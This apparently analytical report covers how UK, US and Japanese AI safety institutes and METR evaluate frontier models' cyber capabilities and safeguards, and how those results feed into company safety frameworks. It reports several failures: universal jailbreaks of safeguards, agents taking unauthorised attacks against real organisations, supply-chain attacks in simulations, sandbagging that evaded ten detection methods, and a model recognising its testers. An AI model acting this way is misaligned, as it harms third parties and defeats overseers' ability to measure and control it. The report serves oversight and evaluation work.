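The American testers measured models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5 per cent), and the best of the other models they tried solved 14 (35 per cent). A month later, o1 solved 18 (45 per cent). The testers called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards, and in most cases got round them with publicly known methods.

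These results no longer apply to current models, and CAISI now lists Cybench among its historical benchmarks. But the results did show that two governments could test a company's unreleased model and publish numbers about it without losing the company's cooperation.

### From hacking puzzles to whole networks

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of testing, was the institute's first public analysis of how frontier models were changing. Models were improving at cyber tasks of every difficulty, and better tools consistently raised their scores. But the models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages, according to the summary in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

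UK AISI tests models' ability to attack computer networks on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73 per cent of UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

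OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the ranges. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

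With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

UK AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for its shorter cyber tasks doubled every 8 months, or grew about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months at 80 per cent reliability, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend implied. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all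 cyberattack*. UK AISI warns that its trend curve is an imperfect model of past results and doesn't predict future ones.

The ranges are also easier than most real targets. They have no active defenders or security software, testers don't penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm, and there is always a route to the goal. UK AISI therefore couldn't determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn pointed out. The tests support the narrower but still worrying conclusion that a model with a foothold in a small, badly protected company network can sometimes take over the rest by itself.

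### The joint test of summer 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company planned to release its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June.

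On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11, and the most capable American models had averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

The averages make Kimi K3 look less dangerous than it may be. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker might do about as well by trying ten different badly protected companies, so it matters little whether any one of them notices the attempt.

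The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never built an exploit that lets an attacker run any code, which is the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

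The institutes ran only selected tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the tests.

### Safeguards that testers broke

Safeguard testers look for "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly any forbidden request, so an attacker who finds one does not need a new jailbreak for each request.

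UK AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had given them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from confirming that the final version worked. The episode shows why companies cooperate with the institute, and that the public can conclude little from a company's statement that the institute tested its safeguards.

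In 2025 CAISI, the American institute, found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

Jailbreaks have become harder to find by hand. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The time experts need to find a jailbreak may therefore soon stop being a good measure of safety.

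Fixing a flaw helps less with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded it can remove the safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. In October 2026, UK AISI studied the alternative of leaving dangerous material out of the training data for protein models. This was effective and did little damage to other abilities, but further training could undo it in some cases.

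### What models do unasked

Until last summer, most published evidence on models' own tendencies came from staged tests. For instance, UK AISI has examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research and whether they "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI's trends report found that models could sandbag when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously.

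An accident then provided much stronger evidence of unwanted behaviour. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual transfers of data out of the institute's research systems during a routine cyber test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the institute changed its testing procedures as a result and spoke of "a shift in the risk landscape".

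UK AISI followed up with two studies. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software or services that the real target relies on. In October it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the July incident.

The incident is good evidence that agents will sometimes go far beyond their instructions, because the targets were real. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the institute had given the agents hacking tasks and internet access and had switched off some of their filters, and few customers do all of that. The incident also shows that testing can itself be dangerous, and that a government laboratory can fail to contain a model just as a company can.

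### Measuring the distance to Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed published results are its assessments of Chinese models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Six of the nine benchmarks help explain the difference.

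| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Could developers see the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, school mathematics | 96% | 96% | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 90% | 96% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 74% | 81% | Yes |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% | Yes |
| PortBench, translating programs into another language | 44% | 78% | No |
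| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% | Hardly |

DeepSeek's model did much worse than GPT-5.5 on the two benchmarks whose tasks it was unlikely to have seen. Familiarity and difficulty probably both help explain why the gap varies between benchmarks. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, as many developers do. But the gap is just as large on the hacking puzzles, which are public, and the mathematics test is so easy for both models that it could hardly show a gap.

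To convert these scores into months, CAISI first estimates each model's ability with a statistical model of the kind NIST recommends. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI then looks up when American models were at DeepSeek V4 Pro's level. The answer depends on which fields CAISI includes and how it weights them, and it chose to weight all five equally.

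The gap looked smaller by summer. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December in overall ability and one from February, four months earlier, in cyber ability. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, but its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed them performing like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

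Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment that called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, and in their own simulated tests simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never got past those of Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and profits from a reputation for safety, which is a reason for some caution about its comparison with its own products, but not about CAISI's finding on capability.

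### A score that rose thirteenfold

Japan's institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in October. The model's first score was implausibly low, at 0.61 points out of 16, because its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 2.80. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the results in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Staff read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the marking tool. They changed three settings for how the testing software handled the model's reasoning from one step to the next. GLM-5.3 then submitted work on every task and scored 8.34, nearly 14 times its first result. GLM-5.2's score rose only to 3.37. The institute couldn't say which of the three changes mattered most.

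The table converts the published ExploitBench results into percentages of the maximum score.

| Model | Japan, first settings | Japan, revised settings | American centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 21.0% | 21.4% in its own report, 24% in the joint one |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.8% | 52.1% | About 61%, from the best of three tries |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6% | No new figure | 38.1% |

Competent testers using the same 41 tasks can evidently get results that differ by several percentage points even when nothing has gone wrong. The Japanese staff caught their error because they became suspicious when a new model did worse than the old one. If GLM-5.3 had scored 4 points instead of 0.61, they might have published that as a modest improvement and missed that the model could build the most serious kinds of exploit for eight of the 41 flaws.

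The case also shows how quickly findings become outdated. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 was already public by then, and the institute's next report, four weeks later, superseded that conclusion. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost about $679, so cost alone would not have prevented an earlier test.

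### What else limits the findings

Even with the right settings, a model's score depends on how much computing power it is allowed to use, which testers usually cap to save money. When UK AISI raised the caps, models solved harder tasks, and frontier progress appeared to move at a different speed. Its estimate that the cyber time horizon doubled every 4.7 months used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The limit on The Last Ones is 100 million. A state with a large budget could set a higher one, so the published results show what a model did within a given limit, which may not be the most it could do.

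Short access makes weak elicitation more likely, and it also means the institute may finish its work on a version that the company never sells. Mythos Preview's results changed between two versions a month apart, and GPT-5.5's safeguards changed after the test. A company can truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model even if customers get a different version. The institutes can best address this by testing again after release, which the American agreements allow.

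Some models may also recognise a test. When UK AISI ran an agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. Sandbagging is also hard to detect. In an exercise that UK AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried ten detection methods but couldn't reliably tell those models from honest ones. There is no sign that either problem has distorted the high cyber scores, since a model can't easily fake a working exploit. Poor results on dangerous tasks and good behaviour in propensity tests are a greater worry.

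Some benchmarks have also become too easy. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, five models all scored between 95 and 100 per cent on three mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of them. UK AISI had the same problem when a single model completed both of its cyber ranges within weeks of the first success on either. Experts need a long time to build a harder range, and the next model may complete it quickly too.

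In a further effort to deal with such problems, NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, a platform meant to grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If NIST keeps the questions secret, it could earn outsiders' trust by releasing old ones once it has replaced them.

### Whether the comparisons are political

Critics have called the American comparisons with Chinese models political, and they have some grounds. The centre's first big report of this kind, in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* put censorship and the global spread of Chinese models alongside the technical results. Whether a model repeats Chinese government positions may matter to a buyer,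 but it has little to do with the model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

CAISI's choice of model versions is also open to criticism. Its capability tests of GLM-5.2 used American models with their outer safeguards disabled, versions the public can't get. Its safeguard tests used American models with those safeguards on and Chinese models without any such additions. CAISI had good reasons, since a refusal would hide an ability, and people who run a downloaded model themselves don't get the developer's outer safeguards. Still, a reader who combines the two results will picture an American product that isn't on sale, with the capabilities of one version and the safeguards of the other.

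CAISI has responded to the charge that it selects favourable tests. It says it committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. It also used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Some of its published results are unfavourable to American companies. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding the year before that DeepSeek lagged on cost. It also judged GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models, though easier than the American models it tested.

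UK AISI's measurements are the best check on CAISI's, because the British institute has no instruction to promote American AI. Its estimates of GLM-5.2's cyber ability are close to CAISI's, and both institutes find that the Chinese models trail American ones. CAISI's measurements therefore look sound, but its choice of which results to publish is harder to defend. The list of publications on its website shows no assessment devoted to a named American model since the joint tests of 2024, although CAISI has tested dozens. American models appear only in comparisons where Chinese ones do worse. CAISI has published how GLM-5.2 responds to malicious requests, but not what it found when it tested the latest models from OpenAI or Anthropic before their release.

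## How government evaluations fit into companies' safety frameworks

Developers see the results of government tests even when the public doesn't. Each company then decides what the results mean under a safety framework it wrote itself. How much a test can influence a release therefore depends largely on the framework's provisions for outside testers.

### What the frameworks say about outside testing

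None of the safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft appears to make a model's release depend on a government test. The frameworks differ in the roles they give outsiders.

| Framework | What outsiders do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Review some risk reports, usually after executives have approved them | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
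| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test a model before release if OpenAI thinks the launch warrants it and a suitable tester is available | Company leaders, with a board committee overseeing them |
| Google, February 2025 | Receive information, if they are governments and Google finds a serious unmitigated danger | Google's own governance bodies |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Join in-depth assessments where Microsoft considers it appropriate | Executives in charge of AI governance |

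In all four cases, an outside finding can change a release only by persuading the company's own decision-makers.

The timing of a review can also weaken its findings. Under its policy, Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on a risk report before the two executives decide. After they approve the report, Anthropic gives it to its board and its oversight trust. Within a week of that, it sends the report to reviewers for formal external review and asks for public comments within 30 days. A damning review would probably come too late to affect the decision it was about, though it could influence the next one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board looks at a report, and may require this later.

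In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leaders can approve or reject its advice. The group can consider an institute's test, among other things. These rules have probably changed since. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now regards its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

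The EU's code of practice and the White House accord of September 2026 set firmer requirements for outside checks, though private firms can do the checking. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the accord after publishing the frameworks in the table, so the next versions of those frameworks may give outsiders a larger role.

### From a test to a system card

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, normally published when the model is released. Before release, an institute's findings can lead the developer to change the model. For example, UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 prompted OpenAI to repair the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, but nothing obliged the company to wait for the institute to check the repair.

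The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, shows how an outsider's findings get into print. The outsider was METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the subject was the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) describes the process:

1. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a member of staff available for an interview.
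2. METR had access to the model for ten business days and could read its reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a contest in training a small language model quickly.
3. METR drafted a summary, and Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it.
4. METR approved the final wording, and Anthropic printed it in the card.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, and it didn't announce that it had reached its threshold for automated research until November. METR did the assessment unpaid, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic. With ten days and a handful of tasks, METR might have caught a large error in Anthropic's figures, but probably not a subtle one.

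### Evidence, a second opinion or a gate

An outside test can affect a company's decision in three ways. First, the company can weigh the result as evidence alongside its own test results, without having to tell anyone how much the outside result counted. UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 and METR's test of Mythos 5.1 both seem to have worked this way.

A government evaluation can be a second opinion that the company has to answer. The company may still release the model over the tester's objection, but it must first explain publicly why it disagrees.

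An evaluation can also be binding, meaning that the company cannot release the model without the tester's consent. Medicines agencies work this way. A developer could voluntarily give an institute this power by promising in its framework never to release a model that the institute judged to be over a threshold. None of the four companies appears to have made such a promise.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent oversees safety decisions through a committee that can halt a release. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. A company can evidently accept a body that can block its releases, at least when the company's own nonprofit controls that body.

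Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, decide which of them must argue for the safety of their systems, and judge which arguments are adequate. Anthropic has not offered to submit to such oversight alone because it fears that less careful rivals would carry on, which is also why it dropped its promise to pause.

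### When the institute finds the model above the threshold

The three arrangements differ mainly when the company and the institute disagree. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has built a new model and repeated its trial with 60 novices. With the model, 6 of 30 people break into the practice network, and without it 2 of 30 do. The uplift is 13 percentage points, below Alder's threshold of 20. An institute runs its own trial of the same size, in which 12 of 30 succeed with the model and 2 of 30 without it. The uplift in that trial is 33 points, well above the threshold.

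Chance could explain the disagreement. The two estimates are 20 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 13 points, so two well-run trials of the same model would quite often differ by this much. Pooling the trials gives 18 of 60 against 4 of 60, an uplift of 23 points with an interval from about 10 to 37, so the true figure could be above or below 20.

Pooling also assumes that both trials measured the same thing. If the institute's engineers gave their novices better tools, its trial measured what people could do with some expert help, while Alder's measured what they could do with the product as sold. Both are worth knowing, but Alder hasn't specified in its framework which one the threshold refers to.

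If the institute's result counts only as evidence, Alder's managers will explain it away by pointing to a difference in method. They can do so without being dishonest, because any two trials differ in some respect. Their launch date gives them a reason to look for such a difference.

If Alder must answer, it has to commit to a particular explanation that outsiders can check, such as that customers can't get the tools the institute used. If a competent programmer could build those tools in a weekend, everybody can see that the answer is poor. But Alder could still publish a poor answer and release the model the same day, so the duty to answer needs a waiting period, and the institute needs the right to publish a reply.

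With a gate, Alder has to wait until the institute is satisfied. If a larger joint trial takes six weeks and the model would earn $10 million a day, the wait costs $420 million, and the institute may be wrong. Few institutes have the staff to resolve such disputes quickly. In the United States, a gate would also have given considerable power over releases to the officials who interfered with the testing centre's leadership and publications in 2026.

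A default rule would strengthen the duty to answer without these drawbacks. Alder could promise to treat the threshold as reached whenever either party's result is above it, until a further trial settles the disagreement. This would rarely force Alder to abandon a model, because crossing a threshold usually obliges a company only to add safeguards and test them. Alder would launch with its filter and account checks in place, and could remove them later if the joint trial's result was 12 points.

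The rule would also have to stop Alder from changing the threshold during the dispute. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any frontier company to modify a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. That update may well have been an improvement, but a company shouldn't be able to win a dispute over whether a model crossed a threshold by redefining the threshold.

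For now, a duty to answer combined with this default seems the best of these arrangements. A gate would make sense only once a law gave an institute enough staff and a deadline for its decisions, and gave companies a way to appeal.

### Why the second test should differ from the first

A second test adds more if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose Alder's test misses a real crossing 30 per cent of the time, and so does the institute's. If their errors are independent, both tests miss it 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the institute runs the same test in the same way, it misses the same crossings as Alder, and the figure stays at 30 per cent.

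Real tests fall in between. If *m* is the chance that each test misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*). With *m* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.5, this is 19.5 per cent.

A company and an institute can make the same mistake for many reasons. They may use the same public benchmark or the same limit on computing power. The company may give the institute a weaker version of the model than the final one. A model that recognises tests may hold back in both the company's tests and the institute's. Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote one of the reviews in the company's August report, and its errors are unlikely to be independent of those of the people who trained it and wrote the report. A joint test by two institutes, like the one on Kimi K3, also counts as only one independent opinion.

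The benefit also depends on how the company combines the results. Suppose each test misses 30 per cent of real crossings and also raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of models below the threshold. If the errors are independent, the possible rules perform as follows.

| Alder adds safeguards if | Real crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test shows a crossing | 30% | 10% |
| Either test shows a crossing | 9% | 19% |
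| Both tests show a crossing | 51% | 1% |

In the last row, a company uses a reassuring result from the institute to overrule a worrying one of its own. It would miss more crossings than if the institute had never tested the model. A framework allows this if it only commits the company to "take account of" government results.

An institute therefore adds most when its methods differ from the company's. This is in tension with the common standards that governments, companies and the institutes' own network all say they want. Without common methods, the results for two models are hard to compare, and a company that disagrees with an institute can always blame the method.

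An institute and a company can agree on standards for what the threshold means, how to report uncertainty and which version of the model to test, and still write their own tasks. They can also share a small set of tasks to check that both are running the model properly. Japan's institute got an implausibly low first score for GLM-5.3 because of its software settings, and another tester's result on the same tasks would have exposed the error at once. If the institute's and the company's results match on the shared tasks but differ on the rest, the difference probably comes from the tasks themselves.

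A common test can still be the better choice if it misses far fewer crossings than the alternatives. Two independent tests that each miss 30 per cent of crossings together miss 9 per cent, so a standard method that misses only 5 per cent would do better, even if everyone used it. But nobody knows the true miss rate of any test for dangerous capabilities, so it is safer to have some variety. Even an institute test that misses 70 per cent of crossings would reduce the share missed at Alder from 30 to 21 per cent, provided its errors are independent.

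### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best-documented case in 2026 of an outsider checking a frontier company's conclusions involves METR rather than a government. METR examined Anthropic several times between September and November, and the terms changed each time.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic damage by pursuing their own aims. It drew only on the internal version of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much more thorough, taking the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports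 in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic had meanwhile announced it was giving a team of six from METR its own hardware and a place to work.

| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Company data, and the model for ten business days | Could edit the text, which METR then approved |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
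| Assessment of acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Team inside the company, from October | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto over the risk analysis |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR says that, for the November assessment, Anthropic supplied data on each stage of training, computing power, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It controlled its methods and conclusions, and it had the right to tell readers when a redaction affected an important finding.

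Anthropic used that right. METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions on risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, since any competitor would be interested in what makes research faster, but the removal means the public can't check the central conclusion. Bot Mutiny adds that, halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

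METR disclosed two pressures on its judgment. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Government institutes also depend on companies' goodwill for access.

### A disagreement about a factor of two

The dispute was over whether automation had helped to double the pace of Anthropic's progress, which would put the company over its threshold for automated research. Since July 2026, Anthropic has needed only to "observe or expect" the doubling to cross the threshold.

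In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

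In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. The published part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included, either because data on Anthropic's models alone understate its earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

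METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic's wording doesn't require AI to cause the whole doubling, so a doubled pace with a large contribution from AI is enough to meet the threshold. A company that wanted to stay below its threshold could instead count only AI's share, which on a simple reading would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the original.

No test could have settled whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03. The useful disagreement was about what to tell people under that uncertainty, since an early warning isn't of much use if the company gives it only when it is sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its "early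 warning threshold" at that time.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

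There is little evidence that METR caused this change, and securities law separately gives a company strong reasons to be careful in such a filing. In a partial public response, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's policy specifies what reviewers should cover, but its section on external review doesn't require the company to reply to them.

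A model that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold counts as "highly capable" and can trigger a compulsory outside review. Anthropic based its November statement on models that don't exist yet, so it could argue that none of its present models is highly capable and that its next report needs no review. Denying the crossing to reviewers would look odd, though, after announcing it to investors.

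METR had already objected once to how Anthropic judged this threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of research ability had become too easy for its models, and its report that month relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of the survey. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By August, Anthropic was at least arguing about a measured rate of progress. A critic that cannot block a release can thus raise the standard of evidence, if it is allowed to publish and the company expects it to review the evidence again.

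### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews

OpenAI has changed its procedures in a way that could give outside tests a clearer role. eWeek reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked real organisations in summer 2026, the company introduced requirements for safe development that vary with the level of risk. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now also prepares safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

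A safety case is more useful to an institute than a general assurance because the institute can challenge a specific claim. In Alder's dispute, the claim would be that the model gives novices less than 20 points of uplift. Alder would have to list the institute's trial as evidence against the claim and explain why it relied on its own trial instead. Any reviewer who knew of the institute's trial would notice if Alder left it out.

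The review before staff use is the more important innovation, because a test before public release comes too late if the danger is that a model will escape from the developer's computers or sabotage the developer's research. Anthropic's August report also describes a review before internal deployment, so two leading companies now have a set stage when they could bring in an institute.

Neither review appears to require one. When a company writes, reviews and approves its own safety case, its documentation improves, but its assumptions may go unchallenged at every stage. OpenAI could correct this by sending the case to an institute when the internal review begins and adding the institute's comments to the file that OpenAI's leaders and board committee read. Outsiders would also need at least a summary to know whether the company had answered the comments.

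### Risks that the institutes rarely test

Government testing covers the frameworks' risks unevenly. The institutes often test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and publish the results. They have also tested models' knowledge of biology and chemistry, although much of that work is secret. UK AISI studies sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treat AI speeding up research inside a developer as a severe risk, but no institute appears to publish regular estimates of the speedup. CAISI's official tasks don't explicitly include measuring it.

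The omission is partly a matter of method. An institute can find out in a few days whether a model can break into a practice network, but the acceleration of research depends on a company's staff and computing power as well as its models. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before.

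Cotra explains how both could be roughly true. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better algorithms. To double the overall pace through algorithms alone, a company would have to improve them perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

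An institute that found a model made programmers five times faster would therefore still need the kind of internal data that METR received to know whether the company had crossed its threshold. Tests of the model alone are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

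Internal use is the other large gap. Most government tests take place shortly before or after a public release, but a company's staff may have used the model for months by then, with fewer restrictions than customers have. The frameworks differ on this. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that significantly increase the risks from misalignment or automated research, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and only "in some cases" those the company uses internally, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe, and that its internal practices go further.

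California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office that receives them handles emergencies and has no laboratory for testing models. UK AISI has one, and the American centre's 2024 agreements covered access to models before release, so both could test models in internal use if they got access earlier, without a new kind of institution. A developer could tell the institute when most of its employees will first get a model and let the testers start that day.

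## Secrecy and independence in government testing

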